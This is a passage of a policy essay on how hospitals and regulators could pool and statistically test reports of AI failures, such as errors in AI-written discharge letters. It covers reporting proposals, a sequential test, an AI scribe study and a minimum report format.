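Stein and colleagues propose that governments link information on where organisations use a model, how people use it, and what goes wrong. The company hosting the model could supply the number of requests by industry and region. Governments could ask companies to share such data voluntarily or require it by law. Britain's Office for National Statistics does both, receiving combined data from payment companies and requiring businesses to answer some surveys. These request counts are the most promising source of denominators for failure rates in any of the proposals, but totals for a whole industry would be too coarse, since a figure for "health care" would combine discharge letters with staff rotas.

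*Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns* (Gailmard, Spence and colleagues, 2025) compares 11 existing reporting systems in areas such as medicine, aviation and cybersecurity. It recommends requiring AI developers to report a narrow set of severe events and letting users report lesser harms voluntarily. A central office would pass each report to the regulator with the right expertise, which could use its existing powers, such as recalls.

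Starting mandatory reporting with severe events would keep regulators from receiving more reports than they can handle. But one letter with the wrong appeal deadline is not a severe event, however many offices send similar letters. As with the forty banks whose losses each fell below the EU's threshold, the fault would show up only if people reported it voluntarily. Voluntary reports therefore matter more than mandatory ones for small faults that many units share.

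In *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation*, Dai, Raji and colleagues (2025) propose that people affected by a particular AI system report their bad experiences to an administrator, who looks for patterns and acts on them. The administrator could be the vendor, a customer such as a hospital group, or an outside body. A vendor knows when it changed the model and can repair it, but may prefer to ignore or hide what it finds. An outside body can apply legal or public pressure, but may know little beyond the reports.

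Reporting systems in other fields also show that collecting reports is not enough unless someone looks for patterns across them. The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau passes each complaint to the bank concerned, which must respond. Academics who analysed the complaints together found worrying trends, but the bureau's process concentrates on resolving individual complaints. Similarly, each of the county's forty branches corrected its own letter. The officials who run the US vaccine reporting system, by contrast, look for harms that appear unusually often across all the reports.

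| Proposal | What people report | Who reports | Who receives it | Protection | Power to act |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithmovigilance | Suspected harms, in technical detail | Anyone in contact with the system | A public site or private database | Limited access to sensitive reports | Not settled |
| Linked government monitoring | Use, incidents and effects | Mainly companies | Governments | Anonymised or donated data | New safety measures, if governments adopt them |
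| Mandatory and voluntary tiers | Severe events, plus lesser harms | Developers must, users may | A central office, then regulators | Safe harbours and anonymity | Regulators' existing powers |
| Aggregated individual reporting | Personal bad experiences | Anyone affected | Vendor, customer or outside body | Depends on the design | Repair, changes in use or outside pressure |

### Testing reports as they arrive

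An administrator who looks at the reports every day needs a way to tell a pattern from chance. In *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence*, Dai, Gradu and colleagues (2025) developed a test that finds groups of people whom a system harms disproportionately and updates its result after every report.

The test needs four inputs:

- a list of groups, which may overlap
- each group's share of all the people who use the system or are subject to it
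- the highest acceptable chance of a false alarm
- a factor, β, that sets how over-represented a group must be among the reports

For each group, the null hypothesis is that its share of reports is less than β times its share of users. If β is 2 and a group makes up 10% of users, the null hypothesis is that it files less than 20% of the reports.

One version of the test works like a series of bets against the null hypothesis. The stake starts at 1, and each report multiplies it by

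1 + λ(x − βm)

Here m is the group's share of users, x is 1 if the report comes from the group and 0 otherwise, and λ, between 0 and 1, sets the size of the bet. With λ at 0.5, a report from the group in the example multiplies the stake by 1.4, and any other report multiplies it by 0.9. If the group files exactly 20% of reports, the average multiplier is 0.2 × 1.4 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 1, so the stake does not grow on average. If it files half of them, the stake grows quickly. In the full method, λ changes as reports come in.

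The alarm sounds when a group's stake reaches the number of groups divided by the acceptable chance of a false alarm, which is 290 for 29 groups and a 10% limit. A group for which the null hypothesis is true has at most a 1 in 290 chance of ever reaching that stake, so the chance of any false alarm among the 29 groups is at most 10%, no matter how often the administrator looks. The group that files half the reports would typically set off the alarm after about 50 of them.

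An alarm shows that a group is over-represented among the reports, which may be because it suffers more harm or because it reports more readily:

share of reports ÷ share of users = relative risk × relative reporting

Relative risk is the group's rate of harm divided by the average rate. Relative reporting is the group's number of reports per harm divided by the average number. Suppose a group's share of reports is 1.75 times its share of users. If its relative reporting is at most 1.25, its relative risk is at least 1.75 ÷ 1.25 = 1.4. Analysts cannot tell from the reports alone whether the 1.25 is right, so they have to estimate or assume it. The test also treats reports as independent, which is doubtful when a news story prompts many at once.

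The researchers tried the test on real reports of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle, after COVID-19 vaccination. With 29 age and sex groups and β set to 2, the betting version would have flagged men aged 18 to 29 on March 23, 2021, after 61 reports, and boys aged 12 to 17 on May 8, after 241 reports. Published studies later confirmed that young men faced the greatest risk. But the researchers had selected only reports that mentioned myocarditis, so the test would have helped only after someone suspected that harm.

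The second trial used real mortgage refusals from 2019 at three of the largest US lenders, but simulated which applicants would complain. It counted a refusal as harmful if the applicant had a healthy debt-to-income ratio. With 115 groups and β at 1.2, the betting version raised its first alarm after an average of 403 to 638 reports, depending on who complained. The groups it flagged first had, on average, 1.65 to 1.70 times the normal risk. With β at 1.8, the first alarm took between about 4,600 and 16,400 reports. An administrator who sets β high to avoid false alarms may therefore wait much longer for a real one.

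An administrator could also define the groups by task or model version instead of by people, and replace each group's share of users with its share of uses.

### What already operates

In September 2025 the Joint Commission, which accredits US hospitals, and the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), a non-profit founded by clinicians, released guidance on the responsible use of AI (CHAI, 2025). The Joint Commission (2025) had announced that the partnership aimed to reach more than 80% of US health care organisations and programmes.

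According to the JAMA article *New guidance on responsible use of AI* (2026), the guidance encourages hospitals to add AI incidents to their existing safety reporting systems and to send confidential reports, without identifying details, to independent organisations. These reports can cover near misses, unsafe recommendations and poor performance, according to the National Law Review. Hospitals can send them to Patient Safety Organizations, which already collect reports of other safety incidents, use the Joint Commission's process for especially serious events, or contribute to CHAI's Health AI Registry, which combines blinded reports so that others can learn from them.

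This is the closest thing in US health care to the pool that the 200 hypothetical clinics needed. But reporting is voluntary, and the Joint Commission and CHAI describe their guidance as an "initial, high-level document". Blinding may also prevent registry staff from going back to the hospital that filed a report to ask what the clinician typed.

A study inside one large US hospital system shows what clinicians' reports look like in practice. Dai, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Patient Safety Risks from AI Scribes*, examined comments that doctors left in an AI scribe's app between June 2024 and October 2025:

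| | Number |
|---|---|
| Appointments | 50,123 |
| Appointments with a written comment | 467 (0.93%) |
| Doctors using the scribe | 470 |
| Doctors who left any comment | 55 |
| Comments from the most active doctor | 151 |
| Comments left after removing those unrelated to safety | 390 |
| Comments about medication errors | 72 |

Medication errors, such as wrong doses and misspelled drug names, were the largest category. The next largest, with 67 comments, concerned sleep medicine, apparently because one sleep specialist commented often. An analyst who counted only comments might have concluded that the scribe was especially bad at sleep medicine. Counting how many doctors reported each problem would have reduced that risk.

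The 72 comments amount to about one for every 700 appointments, but this is not an error rate. Nearly nine in ten doctors left no comments, and some may have corrected errors without reporting them.

Public databases cover far more AI systems but in much less depth. The best known include the AI Incident Database, which accepts reports from the public, and a monitor that gathers news stories, run by the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. Balendran and colleagues report that the OECD's monitor had identified 10,196 incidents and hazards since 2014. These databases can show what kinds of harm occur, but most entries are separate news events involving different systems. Dai, Raji and colleagues give the example of police in New Orleans using banned facial recognition software, a case of police conduct rather than a software fault. The county's forty wrong letters would probably never have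 made the news.

The FDA has firmer rules for medical devices, requiring manufacturers, importers and facilities that use devices to report adverse events. Clinicians and patients can report them voluntarily. Gailmard and colleagues recommend using such existing systems for AI failures instead of building separate ones. Using the FDA's system would save work but would help only with products that count as devices, and Dai, Huang and colleagues note that it is unclear whether AI scribes do. If a device's maker had changed the underlying model, the device's name would also not be enough to trace a fault.

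### How AI differs from a drug

Reports of AI failures that give only the model's name would mix old and new versions, because a vendor can change a model overnight without renaming it. Drug reports are less prone to this problem because a drug keeps the same ingredients for years, and a batch number can identify a faulty supply.

The prompt is somewhat like a drug's dose, because changing it changes how much harm the same product does, as Asgari and colleagues showed in their tests of clinical notes. But prompts have no unit of measurement like the milligram, so nobody can tell how two of them compare without testing them.

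Uses are also harder to count than prescriptions. A doctor may ask a model for the same letter three times and send only the last version, which could count as one use or three. Counting finished documents would be more meaningful than counting requests, but Veterans Affairs did not know which documents AI had helped to write.

An AI failure is safer to reproduce than a drug reaction. Doctors sometimes test whether a drug caused a reaction by stopping it and then giving it again, which can be dangerous. With a model, investigators can run the same prompt on the old and new versions without putting any patient at risk. Balendran and colleagues recommend such tests, along with removing parts of the system one at a time to find which caused the error. Investigators would need to run each prompt many times, because a model can answer it differently each time. The vendor would also have to keep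 the old version available.

### When nearly everyone uses one model

The proportional reporting ratio finds harms by comparing reports about one drug with reports about all the others. That comparison becomes unreliable when nearly everyone uses the same AI model.

Suppose a pool holds 1,000 reports, and 960 of them concern one model. Wrong dates appear in 96 of those 960 reports (10%) and in two of the 40 reports about other models (5%), a ratio of 2. The ratio would fall to 1.3 if three of the 40 involved wrong dates, and rise to 4 if only one did. A single report about another model can therefore create or remove a signal. If everyone used the same model, the ratio could not be calculated.

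An analyst can compare the model with itself instead:

| Comparison | What it could reveal | What could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| New version with old | A fault that an update introduced | Units that update first may differ from the rest |
| One task with others | A weakness in one kind of work | Staff may check some tasks more carefully |
| One period with an earlier one | A sudden fault, even after an unannounced change | More use or publicity can also raise the count |

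Comparing tasks would miss a fault that affected all tasks equally, and comparing periods would miss a fault that had been there from the start. Comparing versions works best when some units still use the old one, because publicity would then affect reports about both versions at the same time.

European drug regulators have tested software that looks for sudden rises in reports to EudraVigilance, the EU's database of suspected drug side effects. In *An algorithm to detect unexpected increases in frequency of reports*, the software detected eight of 13 past safety concerns. Some of these were quality defects, which it found through rising reports of harm rather than reports that mentioned a defect. A bad batch is probably the closest thing in medicine to a bad model update, since in both cases a familiar product suddenly gets worse. The software did less well with medication errors, possibly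 because other bodies, such as poison control centres, hold much of that data.

### A minimum report

A useful report can be short if software fills in the technical details:

| Item | Example | Who supplies it |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | Version 7.1, with the product and service used to reach it | Software |
| Task | Discharge letter | Software, or staff from a short list |
| Prompt type | Hospital's standard template | Software |
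| Outcome | Listed a stopped medicine as current; doctor corrected it | Staff |
| Number of uses | 100,000 in June | A monthly total from each hospital |

Software should add the date automatically. Reports should name the product and service because most of the vendor faults described earlier were outside the model. The number of uses has to come separately because the person reporting an error cannot know it. Hospitals must break that number down by version, task and prompt type. None of these items requires a patient's name or any text from the record.

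Suppose 150 hospitals use one model to write a million documents a month. On June 1 they all move from version 7.0 to 7.1. The new version handles most work as well as the old one, but when staff use the standard template for discharge letters, it more often lists medicines the doctor has stopped. This error rises from 2 to 12 in every 10,000 of these letters and stays at 2 in 10,000 in all other documents. Staff report one in every ten errors.

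The hospitals' reports of stopped medicines would then average:

| Documents compared | Uses each month | Reports in May | Reports in June | Chance of June's share being this high if nothing changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All documents | 1,000,000 | 20 | 30 | 10% |
| All discharge letters | 300,000 | 6 | 16 | 2.6% |
| Discharge letters using the template | 100,000 | 2 | 12 | 0.6% |

If the reports did not give the task, an analyst would see a rise from 20 to 30 and might reasonably dismiss it as chance. Knowing the task makes the rise look more suspicious, and knowing the prompt type shows where the fault lies. The monthly totals rule out an increase in the number of letters as the cause. Publicity probably doesn't explain the rise either, because reports about discharge letters written without the template stayed at four.

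But the table shows only the comparisons that found something. An analyst who made 100 comparisons as narrow as the last one would have nearly a 50% chance of getting at least one result that strong by luck. The sequential test guards against this, but it is slower. In June, letters using the template made up 10% of uses but 40% of the reports about stopped medicines. With the settings in the earlier betting example, the test would need about 80 reports to raise an alarm, and collecting them would take more than two and a half months. Waiting seems unwise when patients could take the wrong medicine, so the analyst should treat the June figures as a signal and investigate.

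The analyst would ask a few of the reporting hospitals to run the original notes through both versions 100 times each. If version 7.1 listed the stopped medicine in 40 runs and version 7.0 in only one, the update would be the likely cause. Hospitals could then stop using the template for discharge letters and keep the model for everything else.

Hospitals would also need to find the wrong letters that nobody had reported. Staff would have reported only 12 of the about 120 wrong letters in June. The rest would be among 100,000 letters, which hospitals could check by comparing each letter's list of medicines with the patient's prescriptions. Without knowing the version and prompt type, they would have to search all the discharge letters, or perhaps all the documents.

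### Cost, privacy, liability and noise

The first objection to pooling reports is that nobody will pay for it. *Adverse Event Reporting for AI* (2025), a policy brief from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), replies that a reporting system could start small and rely on partners, without massive new spending or a new agency. A good precedent is RADAR, a project in which academic researchers found some serious drug reactions sooner than the FDA had alone. The FDA also started small when it built Sentinel.

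This does more to address the cost of collecting reports than the cost of investigating them. In the invented case, receiving 30 reports would cost very little, but running the tests and searching 100,000 letters would take skilled staff. Long-term funding is also a problem. Dai, Raji and colleagues acknowledge that many outside auditors depend on grants and eventually disappear, as did UberCheats, a browser extension that collected data from gig workers. Vendors could pay instead, but Stein and colleagues warn that industry-funded monitoring can be poor without the right incentives.

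Privacy is harder to protect in AI reports than in drug reports, because investigators may need the patient's record to reproduce an error. Balendran and colleagues suggest techniques such as artificial data that imitates real records, but this data might not contain the detail that triggered the fault. It would be safer for hospitals to send only the minimum report and keep the prompt and output themselves for a few months. They could then run the tests on their own computers or through their existing contract with the vendor, and share only the results.

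People and companies may also fear that a report will be used against them. Gailmard and colleagues propose safe harbours, which would protect those who report promptly from punishment unless they had been wilfully negligent or committed misconduct. NASA runs the US aviation reporting system, which gives pilots this kind of protection from penalties such as suspension of their flying certificates. Companies could also receive something in return for reporting, such as combined data from the rest of the industry.

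Stein and colleagues point out that when governments have promised companies full confidentiality, commercial interests have sometimes conflicted with public safety. A registry could keep the hospital's name secret while publishing the model version and the fault. This would protect the doctor who reported the error while still letting the vendor's customers learn about it. An independent body would need to keep a record of which hospital filed each report so that investigators could still ask questions.

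The last objection is that the reports will be too noisy to use. Some people will report trivial problems or try to manipulate the results, as when crowds flood a website with hostile reviews, and most will report nothing. Gailmard and colleagues would limit the noise by defining narrowly what to report. Dai, Raji and colleagues would study how people report, and check a sample of reports if necessary. Both approaches are sensible, but noise matters most when someone treats reports as a measurement. Even if the 12 reports in the invented case had missed most of the errors and included one or two mistakes, the analyst would still have known from them which letters to test.
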